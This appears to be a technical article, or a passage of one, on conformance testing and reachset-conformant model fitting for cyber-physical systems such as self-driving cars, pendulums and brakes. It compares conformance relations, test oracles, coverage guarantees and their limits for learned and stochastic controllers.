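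*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives an even simpler example. A pendulum hangs at rest, and one disturbance nudges it by a small angle *a* to the left or right. At each of the next two time steps it is at either *a* or −*a*, so the reachable set at both steps is {*a*, −*a*}. A recording of *a* followed by −*a* passes at both steps, although producing it would take a second nudge.

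### Three ways for a model to match a system

Researchers distinguish three relations between a model and a system. Reachset conformance, as described earlier, compares outputs moment by moment, and trace conformance compares whole runs. The strictest relation, *simulation conformance*, requires that the model reproduces the system's internal states as well as its outputs, all in the same run. For the pendulum, this would mean matching the angular velocity even if the test measures only the angle. (The name comes from the idea that one system can imitate another, and has nothing to do with driving simulators.)

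A stricter conformance relation lets a tester infer more about the system from a proof about the model. Reachset conformance is enough to transfer safety properties, such as "the car never touches the obstacle", and Althoff (2023) points out in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* that it is also necessary. A tester who only cares about that obstacle can ignore the impossible braking, because both hard-braking cars were inside the envelope until they had stopped or almost stopped.

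The hard braking might still matter to the driver behind. "The car never loses more than 8 m/s within one second" is true of every run of the model, but both hard-braking cars violate it while staying inside the envelope. Reachset conformance doesn't transfer this statement from the model to the car, because the statement compares two moments of the same run. Trace conformance does, along with everything else about the outputs that can be expressed in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about order in time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Simulation conformance also transfers statements about states that don't appear in the outputs, such as a limit on tyre slip in a test that records only position.

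*Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) recommends a conformance relation that is as permissive as possible while still transferring the properties of interest. This is sensible, because a needlessly strict relation rejects useful models, but it requires the tester to decide which properties matter before choosing an oracle.

There were practical reasons for choosing the weakest relation. When Althoff added conformance checks to the reachability tool CORA, he argued that no method could ensure trace conformance when measurements are uncertain, because infinitely many true runs could have produced the same recorded run. He also ruled out simulation conformance for real systems, because testers have only measurements of these systems, not their full states.

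Neither obstacle is as serious for driving tests today. Lützow and colleagues, including Althoff, treat measurement noise as one more bounded unknown in the model. Their guarantees then apply to the recorded values, which are the only values an oracle receives, rather than the true ones. A simulator can also log the complete state of the virtual car's body.

According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), even safety transfers from the model to the real system only if the verification algorithm computes sets at least as large as those used to establish conformance. If a tester checks measurements against one tool's loose sets and then proves safety with another tool's tighter ones, some of the measured behavior may lie outside the sets that the proof covers.

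### How much the choice of relation matters

Lützow and colleagues compared the three relations on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) flying in a vertical plane. The pendulum was 5% longer than its model assumed, and the quadrotor was 5% heavier. They used 200 recorded half-second runs to fit bounds on the model's unknowns, such as disturbances and sensor noise. The bounds were just large enough for the model to conform to those runs under one of the three relations. They then tested the model on 100 new runs, and repeated the procedure with 50 different sets of recordings.

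| Model fitted for | New pendulum runs inside the sets at every moment | New pendulum runs reproduced whole | New pendulum runs reproduced with their states | Relative size of the quadrotor's sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Trace conformance | 99% | 98% | 5% | 1.01 |
| Simulation conformance | 100% | 100% | 99% | 1.67 |

The model fitted for reachset conformance contained 99% of the new pendulum runs moment by moment but could not reproduce any of them from start to finish. The model fitted for trace conformance reproduced 98% of them, with sets of almost the same size. For the quadrotor, the reachset model reproduced 0% of whole runs and the trace model reproduced 97%, with sets that differed in size by 1%.

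Reachset conformance lets the fitting program account for each reading with a different choice of disturbances, even if the choices for the third and fourth readings contradict each other, whereas trace conformance requires one choice that accounts for the whole run. Because the program also minimizes the size of the sets, it can leave out any source of variation that isn't needed to account for the readings. It could plausibly leave out sensor noise, since an uncertain starting angle widens the pendulum's sets in much the same way. But a model without noise produces only smooth runs, and real recordings jitter.

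The reachset-fitted model may have come close to many of the runs, even though it reproduced 0% of them. A run counted as reproduced only if a search found values for the unknowns that matched every reading to within a millionth, while the noise in the angle readings went up to 0.005 radians. The search could also miss solutions, so all the percentages for whole runs are lower bounds. But it found solutions for 98% of the runs with the trace-fitted model, so a weak search is unlikely to explain the difference between the models.

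An oracle that checks whole runs needs bounds fitted for whole runs. A tester who fits her bounds moment by moment and later switches to the stricter whole-run check could fail every run, good or bad, unless she makes a generous allowance for measurement error. Fitting for whole runs from the start was also faster, because the program has fewer unknowns. It took 1.4 seconds for 100 pendulum runs of 50 steps, compared with 15 seconds for reachset conformance. The resulting model works just as well with a moment-by-moment check.

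It is less clear that this carries over to a driving test. The experiment used short runs of small systems, and the method requires equations without sudden jumps. A hybrid automaton with several modes does not meet that requirement, although each mode on its own might.

### How to check a run as a whole

A moment-by-moment oracle checks separately whether each reading could come from some run of the model, while a whole-run oracle has to find one run of the model that produces all of them. In the braking example, that run must have a single reaction time and a single braking rate, but the readings of 19.5 and 27.1 m require quite different ones. These values remain far apart even with an allowance of 0.1 m for error in each reading, so the tested run fails.

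If the model is linear, the tester can join all the readings into one long list of numbers. The set of lists that the model can produce is again a zonotope, but with many more dimensions. The test with shadows therefore still works, and its directions can now combine readings from different moments.

The distance covered between two readings is one such direction, and it is useful even for nonlinear models. In the braking example, a model car covers between 9.6 and 14.6 m between the one-second and two-second readings. The run with the impossible braking covers 7.6 m and fails this test. The car that brakes less hard, at 10 m/s², covers 12.5 m and passes. To catch it from its positions, the oracle has to search for a model run with the same positions. None exists, because a model car at 19.5 m after one second is at 33.9 m or beyond after two, and this car is at 32.0 m.

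When the simulator logs the full state, it is easier to check one step at a time whether the model could go from each recorded state to the next. If every step is possible, so is the whole run, because the state contains everything about the past that can affect the future. With simulator steps of 0.05 s, braking in the model reduces the speed by 0.3 to 0.4 m/s per step. A car that brakes at 10 m/s² loses 0.5 m/s per step, and one that brakes at 20 m/s² loses 1 m/s. Both fail the check at the first such step, so the tester also learns when the fault began.

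This check has two weaknesses. First, it depends on accurate measurements, because an error of 0.05 m/s in each of two successive speeds would hide the milder fault. Second, the log has to contain every state variable, including the braking rate. If the braking rate is missing, the check allows it to vary between 6 and 8 m/s² during a run, and this looser model would accept the car at 19.5 m stopping short at 32.8 m a second later.

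### Other relations for hybrid systems

Van Osch's *hioco* relation extends Tretmans's ioco to continuous motion. After any sequence of behaviour, the system may continue only in ways the specification allows after the same sequence. Because the permitted future depends on the whole past, hioco excludes the impossible combinations that an envelope allows.

*Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) instead measures how far apart the outputs of two systems are, with a tolerance ε in value and a tolerance τ in time. The tolerance in time helps around sudden changes. If a ball bounces a hundredth of a second later than expected, its velocity has the wrong sign for that hundredth of a second. Comparing velocities at the same instant would then show a large error, while comparing with the nearest suitable instant shows almost none.

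*Conformance Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Mohaqeqi, Mousavi and Taha, 2014) proves that the two relations coincide when both tolerances are zero and the models satisfy several restrictions. One restriction is that the model must be deterministic, which the distance-based relation already assumes. This assumption makes the distance-based relation a poor fit for a controller whose behavior varies. A deterministic model has only one output for each input, so measuring the distance from it amounts to comparing each run with a single expected run, with a looser tolerance.

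Some conformance relations are probabilistic. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines conformance through temporal-logic formulas and checks it statistically, without the system's equations. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) bounds the probability distribution of the distances between two systems' runs. Both compare systems across many runs, so neither replaces a verdict on a single run.

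### The obstacle inside the set

Checking runs as a whole does not help if the sets themselves contain places where no model car would go. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, and the model lets the car pass it on either side, with its centre 1.7 to 2.3 m to the left or right of the obstacle's. Zonotopes are convex, so any single zonotope that covers both options also covers everything between them, including the obstacle. A car that drives straight at the obstacle therefore stays inside the envelope until it crashes.

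This can easily happen by accident, because reachability programs merge branches to save computing time. The tester gets a warning, since the merged envelope overlaps the unsafe set, and a separate collision check would still report a crash. But she could overlook a near miss, in which the car heads for the obstacle and swerves at the last moment, hitting nothing and never leaving the merged set.

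The remedy is to keep a separate envelope for each branch and track which branches are still possible. The oracle should rule out a branch as soon as a reading falls outside its envelope, and fail the run when no branch is left. Without this tracking, a run could pass by being in the left-hand branch at one reading and in the right-hand branch at the next, which is the original problem on a larger scale. Tracking takes little computation during the test, though computing all the branches beforehand may take a lot.

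### The car that never arrives

Every car in the braking example eventually stops, because the invariant of "cruise" forces it to start braking within 0.6 s. Many models have no invariant that forces a switch like this. For example, a car at a red light might be in a mode "wait", with a guard that allows it to drive on once the light is green. A guard permits a switch but doesn't require it, so unless an invariant forces the car to leave "wait", it can stay at the line forever and still follow the model.

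A car that does almost nothing passes every check described so far, including the whole-run and step-by-step ones, because all three conformance relations require only that the system does nothing the model couldn't do. The fault is realistic, since Amini and colleagues saw cars fail to move off at a green light when they watched videos of flaky tests. Tretmans closed the same loophole for discrete software by counting silence as an output.

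The modeller can catch a car that never sets off by putting a deadline on "wait". If "wait" may last at most 3 s after the light turns green, then from some later time onwards the entire reachable set lies beyond the line, and a car that is still waiting has left the envelope. The deadline is hard to choose because pedestrians may still be on the crossing, and a limit short enough to catch a stuck car promptly will also fail one that is waiting for them. The model would need to include the pedestrians to distinguish the two. It is often simpler to leave the envelope unchanged and state the goal of crossing the line as a separate requirement.

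### Rules in temporal logic

Engineers can write such requirements in a temporal logic and have a program, called a *monitor*, check each run against them. Menghi and Gaaloul (2019), in *Generating Automated and Online Test Oracles for Simulink Models*, present a tool that generates these monitors automatically. (Simulink is a widely used program for modelling and simulating machines as diagrams of connected blocks.) One of their examples is a satellite that has to turn to a target orientation within 2,000 s and then stay within 2 degrees of it for the rest of the day. As a formula, with time in seconds and angles in degrees, this becomes:

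for all *t* from 2000 to 86,400: |actual(*t*) − target(*t*)| ≤ 2.

A satellite that never turns breaks this rule, so it is the kind of rule that an envelope lacks. Another of their requirements limits how much the target orientation may change within two seconds, so it compares two moments of the same run. A similar rule for the braking car would be *v*(*t*) − *v*(*t* + 1) ≤ 8 at every time *t*, with *v* in m/s, and both hard-braking cars break it.

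The monitors also report by how much a run satisfies or violates a rule. The car braking at 10 m/s² exceeds the limit by 2 m/s and the other one by about 10 m/s, so the tester knows where to look first. The monitors run during the simulation, so they can stop a test as soon as it fails. This saves a lot of time with slow models, such as the satellite model, which took 84 minutes to simulate one day on a 12-core processor. When the hardware's exact properties are still unknown, the tool runs the model with several values from the possible range, such as a sensor accuracy that may be 10% higher or lower.

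Menghi and Gaaloul expressed all 98 requirements of 11 industrial models from two companies. This is good evidence that the language is rich enough for engineers' needs, but little evidence of how many faults the requirements catch. A monitor checks only what someone wrote down. It would fail the earlier car that reacted late and braked hard only if an engineer had written a rule about reaction times or braking rates, whereas the envelope needs no such rule.

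An envelope does not specify what the car was supposed to achieve. The two methods use the same log but miss different faults, so there is a strong case for using both.

### HYTEST checks the order of modes

HYTEST, the tool by Sadri-Moshkenani and colleagues, derives an oracle from a hybrid automaton without computing reachable sets. It first adds a "failing" mode to the automaton for conditions that should never occur. In their running example, a cart moves back and forth to balance an upright pendulum, and the system fails if the cart gets more than 3 m from its starting point. HYTEST also marks the modes that count as reaching the goal as "final", such as "stabilize" for the pendulum. The remaining modes are acceptable but not final.

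During a test, the oracle works out which modes fit the measured values at each sampling time. It fails the run in any of these cases:

- The system jumps between two modes that the automaton does not connect.
- The values fit the failing mode at any sampling time.
- The run ends in a mode that is acceptable but not final, which means that the system did not reach its goal in time.
- The run started in the failing mode and ended in a final one, although a system that has failed should not carry on.
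- The simulation breaks off with an error.

If the values fit no mode, HYTEST reports an error in the hybrid automaton, whereas an envelope-based oracle would report a fault in the vehicle. HYTEST's approach is reasonable if the system is simple and engineers are still drafting its model. With a controller that may behave unexpectedly, the same report could lead the tester to repair a correct model.

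These rules handle two of the gaps well. A car that waits forever ends the test in a mode that is not final, so it fails. The automaton can also have separate modes for passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, so no convex set contains the obstacle. But the rules do not catch impossible motion within a mode. Both hard-braking cars go from "cruise" to "brake" to "stopped" in the right order and stop before the obstacle, so HYTEST would pass them unless the conditions also limited the braking rate.

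Sadri-Moshkenani and colleagues evaluated HYTEST on Simulink models of a cruise control, the pendulum on its cart, a six-legged walking robot, a set of heaters shared between rooms, and an automatic transmission. They created 359 faulty versions by making small changes to the models, following patterns of typical mistakes that came partly from engineers at Delphi, a car parts supplier. HYTEST detected all 359. Randomly generated tests detected 154 (about 43%), and SimCoTest, an established tool that looks for tests whose outputs differ as much as possible, detected 151 (about 42%). Depending on the system, each of these two methods found between 32% and 65% of the faults.

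HYTEST's lead over SimCoTest is impressive, but it might come from better tests, a better oracle or both. HYTEST starts the system in every mode and tries every transition, including those that lead to failure. SimCoTest chooses different tests and judges them by comparing the output with that of a fault-free version, within a tolerance that an engineer has to estimate. Separating the effects of the tests and the oracle would require running each tool's tests with the other's oracle, which the study did not do.

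More direct evidence for the oracle comes from the original models, in which HYTEST found two genuine faults before the researchers added any. In one case, a system made a transition that its automaton did not allow. In the other, a system kept operating after it had failed, although its requirements said it must halt. The other two techniques missed both faults. But these faults cast some doubt on the perfect score. If they were still present when the researchers created the faulty versions, every version of the affected systems would have failed for that reason alone. The researchers do not say whether they repaired the models first.

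The study also provides little evidence about learned controllers, because it describes none. The walking robot switches between hand-designed behaviours, such as heading for the goal and following the edge of an obstacle in either direction. The cruise control and the pendulum are teaching examples from a university control course. The study also did not test how reliable the verdicts are when the same scenario turns out differently each time. Sadri-Moshkenani and colleagues repeated their experiments 30 times to average out randomness in test generation, and they name the detection of flaky tests as future work.

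## Where do the envelope's bounds come from, and do they hold for new runs?

The braking-car example uses reaction times of 0.2 to 0.6 s and decelerations of 6 to 8 m/s² for convenience. For a real car, the bounds have to be determined carefully, because the oracle fails good runs if they are too narrow and passes faulty ones if they are too wide. Some bounds come from data sheets and physics. Others, such as how far a particular car drifts from its planned path, aren't in any data sheet, so engineers record runs of the real system and fit the bounds to the recordings.

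Ordinary model fitting finds the single model that comes closest to the recordings on average, which still allows a few large deviations, so it doesn't provide such bounds. Some older methods work with bounds, but the engineer must state the size of the errors in advance. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* explains that a guess that is too large leaves too many possible models, while one that is too small may leave none.

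*Reachset-conformant identification* estimates error bounds from recorded measurements. The engineer starts with a nominal model, which predicts a single run for each input. She then adds uncertain quantities where the real system may deviate from the model, such as in the braking rate or the sensor readings, and leaves their bounds unknown. A program looks for the bounds that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every measurement at the time it was taken.

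Althoff and Dolan did an early version of this when they enlarged the bicycle model's disturbance until its envelope contained the behaviour of the detailed car model. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes later methods that minimise the uncertainty from those that minimise the reachable sets that result from it. An oracle needs the second kind, because a small uncertainty in heading can become a wide range of positions a few seconds later.

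### Why the fit is a linear program

Suppose a car brakes from exactly 20 m/s at a nominal rate of 7 m/s², and the test records only its speed, after one second and after two. The nominal model predicts 13 and 6 m/s. The engineer allows the braking rate to deviate by up to *a* and each speed reading by up to *s*. A deviation in the braking rate changes the speed twice as much after two seconds as after one, so the reachable speeds are 13 ± (*a* + *s*) and 6 ± (2*a* + *s*).

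If the largest deviation in any recorded run is 0.6 m/s after one second and 1.0 m/s after two, the bounds have to satisfy

*a* + *s* ≥ 0.6 and 2*a* + *s* ≥ 1.0,

and the sum of the two half-widths, 3*a* + 2*s*, should be as small as possible. The best choice is *a* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.2, with a sum of 1.6. Attributing everything to the brakes would give 1.8, and attributing everything to the sensor would give 2.0.

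The conditions and the sum contain only fixed multiples of the unknowns, with no squares or products, so the problem is a *linear program*. Standard solvers find the best solution even with many thousands of unknowns.

Zonotopes keep the problem linear in general. If each generator *g*ᵢ has an unknown scale αᵢ, a measurement *y* lies in the set when *y* = *c* + Σβᵢαᵢ*g*ᵢ for some βᵢ between −1 and 1. The product βᵢαᵢ of two unknowns is nonlinear, but replacing it with one unknown γᵢ and requiring |γᵢ| ≤ αᵢ makes the constraints linear. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) proves that the fit is a linear program if the model is linear and its equations are fixed. If the program also has to find the equations, the problem generally becomes nonlinear, and a solver may return a suboptimal solution.

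For nonlinear models, Lützow and colleagues fit the bounds to a linear approximation and add its largest possible error to the model as extra uncertainty, so that the nonlinear model's reachable sets still contain every recording. On their simulated quadrotor, the extra uncertainty made the sets 7% larger with weak disturbances and 30% larger with strong ones. It can grow without limit where the equations are very steep.

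The engineer still has to choose where the uncertainty enters. If she had allowed only the braking rate to vary, no bound on it could account for a reading of 20.1 m/s at the moment braking begins, because the brakes have had no time to act. The solver would report that no solution exists, and she would know that a source of uncertainty is missing. She gets no such warning if the nominal model is merely poor, because the solver finds the smallest sets for the model it receives, even though a better model might allow much smaller ones.

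### Twenty runs of a real car

The linear program needs smooth equations, so it can't fit a hybrid automaton, which jumps between modes. In *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems*, Roehm, Rausch and Althoff (2022) fitted one with a slower search that works for any model whose reachable sets can be computed. They describe their work as the first demonstration of reachset conformance for a real vehicle.

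The German Aerospace Center had recorded the data with a Volkswagen Passat that steered itself along planned paths at 10 m/s. The car drove a single lane change, a double lane change, a fast double lane change and a slalom, five times each. Runs averaged about 14 s, with 100 measurements per second. The sensors measured position to within 5 cm and heading to within half a degree.

The model combined a bicycle model with a hand-written controller that kept the car on its path. Roehm and colleagues divided the possible states into eight regions and used a separate polynomial approximation of the equations in each. Each of this automaton's eight modes is therefore a region of approximation rather than a driving decision such as "cruise" or "brake". The three unknown bounds were on how much the rates of change of forward position, sideways position and heading could deviate from the equations.

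For each trial combination of bounds, the program computed the reachable sets and recorded their volume and the smallest margin by which any measurement lay inside them, which is negative if a measurement lies outside. It used these results to estimate both numbers for untried combinations, and used the estimates to choose the next trial. This method, called *Bayesian optimisation*, is useful when each trial takes a lot of time or computation. By the thirtieth trial, the search had concentrated on the border between combinations whose reachable sets contain all the data and those whose sets don't, where the smallest valid bounds lie.

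The resulting sets were at most 0.47 m long in the direction of travel and 0.22 m wide. Roehm and colleagues consider this tight enough to verify driving manoeuvres. With more than half a metre of sideways uncertainty, the model might place the car in the next lane.

Much of this width probably comes from the model rather than from variation in the car. Rausch and Oehlerking had earlier fitted a model without mode switches to the same recordings. They started with no uncertainty and added some in the direction of each measurement that fell outside the reachable set. The resulting sets were up to 0.31 m wide laterally, although repeated runs of one manoeuvre never differed by more than 0.12 m at the same moment. Rausch and Oehlerking attribute the remaining 0.2 m or so to the vehicle model and the over-approximation. An envelope this wide could miss a fault that shifts the car by a few centimetres.

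Bounds from gentle driving did not hold for brisk driving, even with the same car and controller. Rausch and Oehlerking fitted the model to three of the four manoeuvres and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each in turn. The model contained all runs of the single lane change and the ordinary double lane change, but failed to contain the fast double lane change and the slalom, the two most dynamic manoeuvres. When they fitted each manoeuvre alone, these two needed a sideways bound of more than 0.01 m/s, while the gentler two needed almost none.

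### What the fit guarantees for the next run

If new runs resemble the recorded ones, a guarantee is available. *Coverage* is the probability that a new run of the system lies inside the envelope throughout. When a linear program fits *d* bounds to *n* runs, the expected coverage is at least

1 − *d*/(*n* + 1).

In the braking example, two readings determine the envelope's two bounds. One deviates by 0.6 m/s after one second, and the other by 1.0 m/s after two. The tester could delete every run that contains neither reading and get the same envelope. In general, at most *d* runs determine *d* bounds.

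Now suppose the tester adds a new run to the *n* old ones and fits the bounds to all *n* + 1. If the new run is not decisive, deleting it leaves the bounds unchanged, so it must lie inside the envelope fitted to the *n* old runs. If all the runs come from the same source, each is equally likely to be decisive, so the probability that the new one is decisive is at most *d*/(*n* + 1). The argument does not depend on how the random errors are distributed.

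This is an average over all the sets of runs that the tester might have recorded. She might be unlucky, record unusually similar runs, and get an envelope that is too narrow. Lützow and colleagues therefore also give a bound with a stated confidence. The coverage is at least 1 − *p* with a confidence of at least

1 − Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *d* − 1. The sum is the probability that an event with probability *p* happens fewer than *d* times in *n* independent attempts.

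Their pendulum model has five bounds. With 500 runs, the expected coverage is at least 1 − 5/501, or 99.0%. The second formula guarantees at least 95% coverage with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶, meaning that the chance of recording a set of runs whose bounds cover less than 95% of new runs is below one in a million. Guaranteeing 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs, which are far easier to collect in a simulator than on a test track.

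Lützow and colleagues checked both formulas on the simulated pendulum by repeating the fit 2,400 times and testing each result on 1,000 new runs. The average coverage was above the guaranteed average in every setting. Only 5 of the 2,400 fits fell below the level that the second formula guarantees with 99% confidence, fewer than the 24 that would have been acceptable. The formulas are conservative because they assume that five runs determine the five bounds, whereas the actual number for reachset and trace conformance averaged between two and three.

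For an oracle, coverage is the share of new runs that pass. If the fitting runs were all acceptable, the share that fails is the rate of false failures, so 98% coverage means about 20 false failures in 1,000 good runs. Coverage does not measure how many faulty runs the oracle catches, since an envelope wide enough to contain every run has 100% coverage and catches none. It also does not measure how often runs visit each part of the envelope.

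### When new runs come from a different source

The guarantee requires the fitting runs and the new runs to come from the same probability distribution. It does not apply to the real car, because the twenty fitting runs were repetitions of four chosen manoeuvres, not random samples of the car's future driving, and because the search was not a linear program. The 86% that the first formula would give for three bounds and twenty runs (1 − 3/21) is therefore not guaranteed, and the predictions for the slalom and the fast double lane change failed.

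The same care is needed when many recordings come from a few long ones. Lützow and colleagues also fitted their model to measurements of an industrial robot, with seven bounds and 200 recordings. The guaranteed average was 97%, and new recordings lay inside the envelope about 98% of the time. However, each recording was a short window from one of the same 34 longer movements, so the result applies to further windows from those movements and is little evidence of how well the bounds would hold for a new movement.

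Test generation can also break the assumption. Many testers use search programs to find scenarios where the car does badly, which deliberately changes the distribution of runs. An envelope that covers 98% of ordinary runs might cover a much smaller share of the runs the search finds, even if the car behaves acceptably in all of them.

Choosing extreme runs for the fit can compensate for this. Rausch and Oehlerking fitted a simple car model to 32 simulations of a detailed one, taken at the corners of the allowed ranges. In the single lane change, for example, the speed was 10 or 20 m/s, the sideways distance 3 or 4 m, and the duration 4 or 12 s. They tested the envelope with 500 random and 500 search-generated runs for each of three manoeuvres. None of the 3,000 runs left the envelope, and the margins were smallest at the corners included in the fit.

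This is good evidence for fitting to extremes when behaviour changes smoothly between them, as it often does for a vehicle with a simple path-following controller. Rausch and Oehlerking expect more sudden changes when the test includes the planning software. A learned controller might brake normally at 10 and 20 m/s but behave quite differently at 14 m/s.

They also tried to estimate the remaining risk with a statistical model that interpolates between tests. For one manoeuvre, the same 500 tests gave an average failure probability of 50%, 1% or practically 0%, depending on a setting for how quickly the model's uncertainty grows away from a tested point. The formula 1 − *d*/(*n* + 1) has no such setting, but it requires random runs from the right distribution.

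### A brake on a test bench

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the method to a real car brake. A hydraulic unit on a test bench built up the commanded pressure, and the pads pressed on the disc and slowed it. The team recorded eight runs, each braking from the equivalent of 100 km/h with a commanded pressure of 54 bar. The runs differed in temperature and in whether the brake was dry, wet or corroded.

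No single nominal model fitted all these conditions well. When the team tuned one model to six of the runs together, its mean squared pressure error was about 8 to 16 times that of models tuned to each run alone. They then added a bound to each of the model's six tuned parameters and fitted the bounds to the same six runs. The envelope contained these six runs, which the fitting required, and also the two runs that the team had held back.

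With six bounds fitted to six runs, the guaranteed expected coverage is only 1 − 6/7 = 1/7, or about 14%. Even this figure is too generous, because the guarantee assumes that the nominal model was fixed beforehand, and the team had tuned it on the same six runs. The successful predictions on the two held-back runs add little evidence, since an envelope that covers only half of all new runs would have a 1 in 4 chance of containing both. The held-back runs were also dry throughout, while the fitting runs included wet and corroded brakes.

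Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would take many more runs and more varied commands. By the formula, six bounds need 119 runs for an expected coverage of 95% and 599 runs for 99%.

The team then doubled a software gain that sets how strongly the pressure controller responds to the gap between commanded and measured pressure. The pressure built faster, and the next run left the old envelope between 0.2 and 0.4 s. An oracle with this envelope would have detected the change, but the engineers may have wanted a faster brake.

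To include the new run, the team updated the bounds, requiring the new uncertainty set to contain the old one shrunk by 1% so that the earlier runs kept most of their influence. The bound on how quickly the pressure responds rose from 1.30 to 1.71, and the bound on the torque reading rose from 0.27 to 0.73. If the engineers approve of the change in the system, this update avoids a complete refit. If they don't, it lets a run pass that should have failed. The updated bounds also come with no guarantee at first, because the runs from before the change no longer come from the same distribution as future runs, and only one run has been recorded since.

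### Fitting the parts separately

A tester may have recordings of a car's parts before the whole car exists. She can fit a model to each part and connect the models. Lützow and colleagues prove that if every part is reachset conformant to its model, the whole system is reachset conformant to the connected model. This holds for parts connected in series or in parallel, and for feedback loops in which each input depends only on earlier outputs.

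The proof takes the parts in the order that signals pass through them. Every output that a real part can produce lies in its model's reachable set. The next model therefore receives every input that the next real part can receive, and its reachable set contains that part's outputs too. In a feedback loop, the same argument applies one time step at a time.

The coverage guarantees also combine. A run can leave the connected envelope only if at least one part leaves its own, so the probability of a miss is at most the sum of the parts' miss probabilities. The expected coverage of the whole is therefore at least 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + …)/(*n* + 1), the same guarantee as fitting all the bounds together. However, the connected envelope is wider, because it combines the worst cases of all parts, even those that never occur together.

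To try this on the brake, the team replaced the hydraulic unit's equations with a small neural network, which has 16 neurons in its hidden layer and predicts the next pressure from the last ten commanded and measured pressures. The team added 18 bounds to account for its prediction errors, 16 of which came out as zero. The resulting pressure sets contained all eight runs but were wider than the physical model's. The team then fitted the friction between pads and disc separately, with three bounds, and connected the two models. The connected model's torque sets were also wider than the physical model's.

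The experiment shows that the construction works, but not how well the result predicts new runs, because the fit used all eight runs and left none for testing. With 21 bounds and eight runs, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The network also stood in for a hydraulic component, a much simpler job than driving a car.

### Faults in the fitting runs

A more basic objection is that fitting an oracle to the controller under test is circular, because the envelope has to contain every fitting run, including the faulty ones. Suppose a tester fits the braking car's reaction time to 500 runs of its controller, and in one of them the controller took 0.8 s to react. The permitted reaction time then becomes 0.2 to 0.8 s. This raises the furthest permitted position after one second from 19.52 to 19.88 m and the furthest stopping point from 45.3 to 49.3 m, so both late cars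 that failed under the original envelope now pass.

An envelope fitted to a controller's own runs can accept the controller's faults as normal behavior. Adding runs increases this risk, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a rare fault. High coverage doesn't rule out the problem. A controller that always reacts after 0.8 s is predictable, so a fit to its runs gives a narrow envelope with high coverage, even if that reaction is too slow.

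The objection is correct, and an envelope fitted to the controller under test cannot show that the controller behaves correctly. It does detect changes from the fitting runs, which is useful when an engineer has approved one version of the software and wants to know whether the next one behaves differently, as with the doubled gain.

Since at most *d* runs determine the bounds, a reviewer can also do a partial check easily by examining those runs instead of all 500. In the example, the run with the 0.8 s reaction is one of them, because it alone sets the upper end of the window. If she rejects it, she can delete it, fit again and examine the runs that now determine the bounds. Deleting runs weakens the coverage guarantee, which assumes that every recorded run counts. She can find the faults that widen the envelope the most this way, but not those that stay within the range of the good runs.

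A stronger reply is to fit only the vehicle model to data. The vehicle's brakes, tyres and sensors respond to commands whether these come from a person, a test bench or an older controller, so the tester can record the commands and use them as the model's input. She then combines the fitted model with a controller model taken from a specification, such as "reacts within 0.2 to 0.6 s". No run of the learned controller influences these bounds, so its faults cannot widen them. By the composition theorem, a run outside the combined model's envelope means that the vehicle or the controller has departed from its own model, and the recorded commands help to show which.

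The vehicle's bounds hold only for commands like those in the recorded runs used to fit them, but a learned controller may steer and brake in ways that no human driver or older controller does. Those runs should therefore include harsh and erratic commands.

The other difficulty is writing the controller's specification, since developers often train a controller because they could not write down its rules. Without a specification, the tester can only feed the learned controller's recorded commands or planned path into the vehicle model. The test then checks whether the car followed those commands or that path. If the controller plans a path into a wall and the car follows it accurately, the run stays inside the envelope.

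The tester can instead fit the whole system to trusted runs, which either have been accepted by a reviewer or come from a driver the tester already trusts. If they are accepted runs of the same controller, the tester gets a useful guarantee that at least 95%, say, of further acceptable runs will pass. The reviewer judges a few hundred runs once, and the oracle judges all later ones. But any fault the reviewer misses becomes part of the envelope. For example, a reviewer watching the video could easily accept the run in which the car reacted after 0.8 s, braked at 10 m/s² and stopped 14 m before the obstacle.

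If the trusted runs come from a different driver, the bounds are not fitted to the learned controller's faults, but the guarantee no longer applies to the learned controller's runs. The controller might brake a little earlier than the trusted driver, or keep further to the right, and fail most of its tests without doing anything dangerous.

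## Can a set judge a controller that draws its actions at random?

An envelope contains every state that a controller may reach, but no information about how often it reaches each one. Suppose two stochastic policies drive the braking scenario 1,000 times each. Both react in 0.2 to 0.6 s and brake at 6 to 8 m/s² in every run. The first policy combines the latest reaction with the gentlest braking in 1 run, while the second does so in 300. All 2,000 runs pass, so the oracle gives both policies the same verdict.

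The difference matters when conditions get slightly worse. For example, if a slippery road reduces the gentlest braking from 6 to 5.2 m/s², a car with the latest reaction would need until 50.5 m to stop, but the obstacle is at 50 m. The second policy would then crash about 300 times in 1,000 runs, and the first about once.

### Draws without a limit

Many policies for continuous actions draw from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so some draws can fall outside the allowed ranges in the braking example. Suppose the policy draws its braking rate from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The range from 6 to 8 m/s² covers two standard deviations on either side of the mean, so 4.6% of draws fall outside it. If the policy draws a new rate every tenth of a second, it makes 20 draws in two seconds of braking. The probability that at least one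 of them falls outside the range is 1 − 0.9545²⁰, or about 61%.

Whether the oracle fails these runs depends on what it checks. A step-by-step check of logged speeds catches every such draw, because the model allows the car to lose only 0.6 to 0.8 m/s in a tenth of a second. That oracle would fail 61% of the runs of a policy that brakes well on average. An oracle that checks only the position would fail practically none, because gentle and hard draws cancel out. Two seconds after braking begins, the random draws give the position a standard deviation of only 0.26 m, while the model allows 2 m either way for a given reaction time. The position can leave the envelope just after braking starts, before the draws have averaged out, but only by millimetres.

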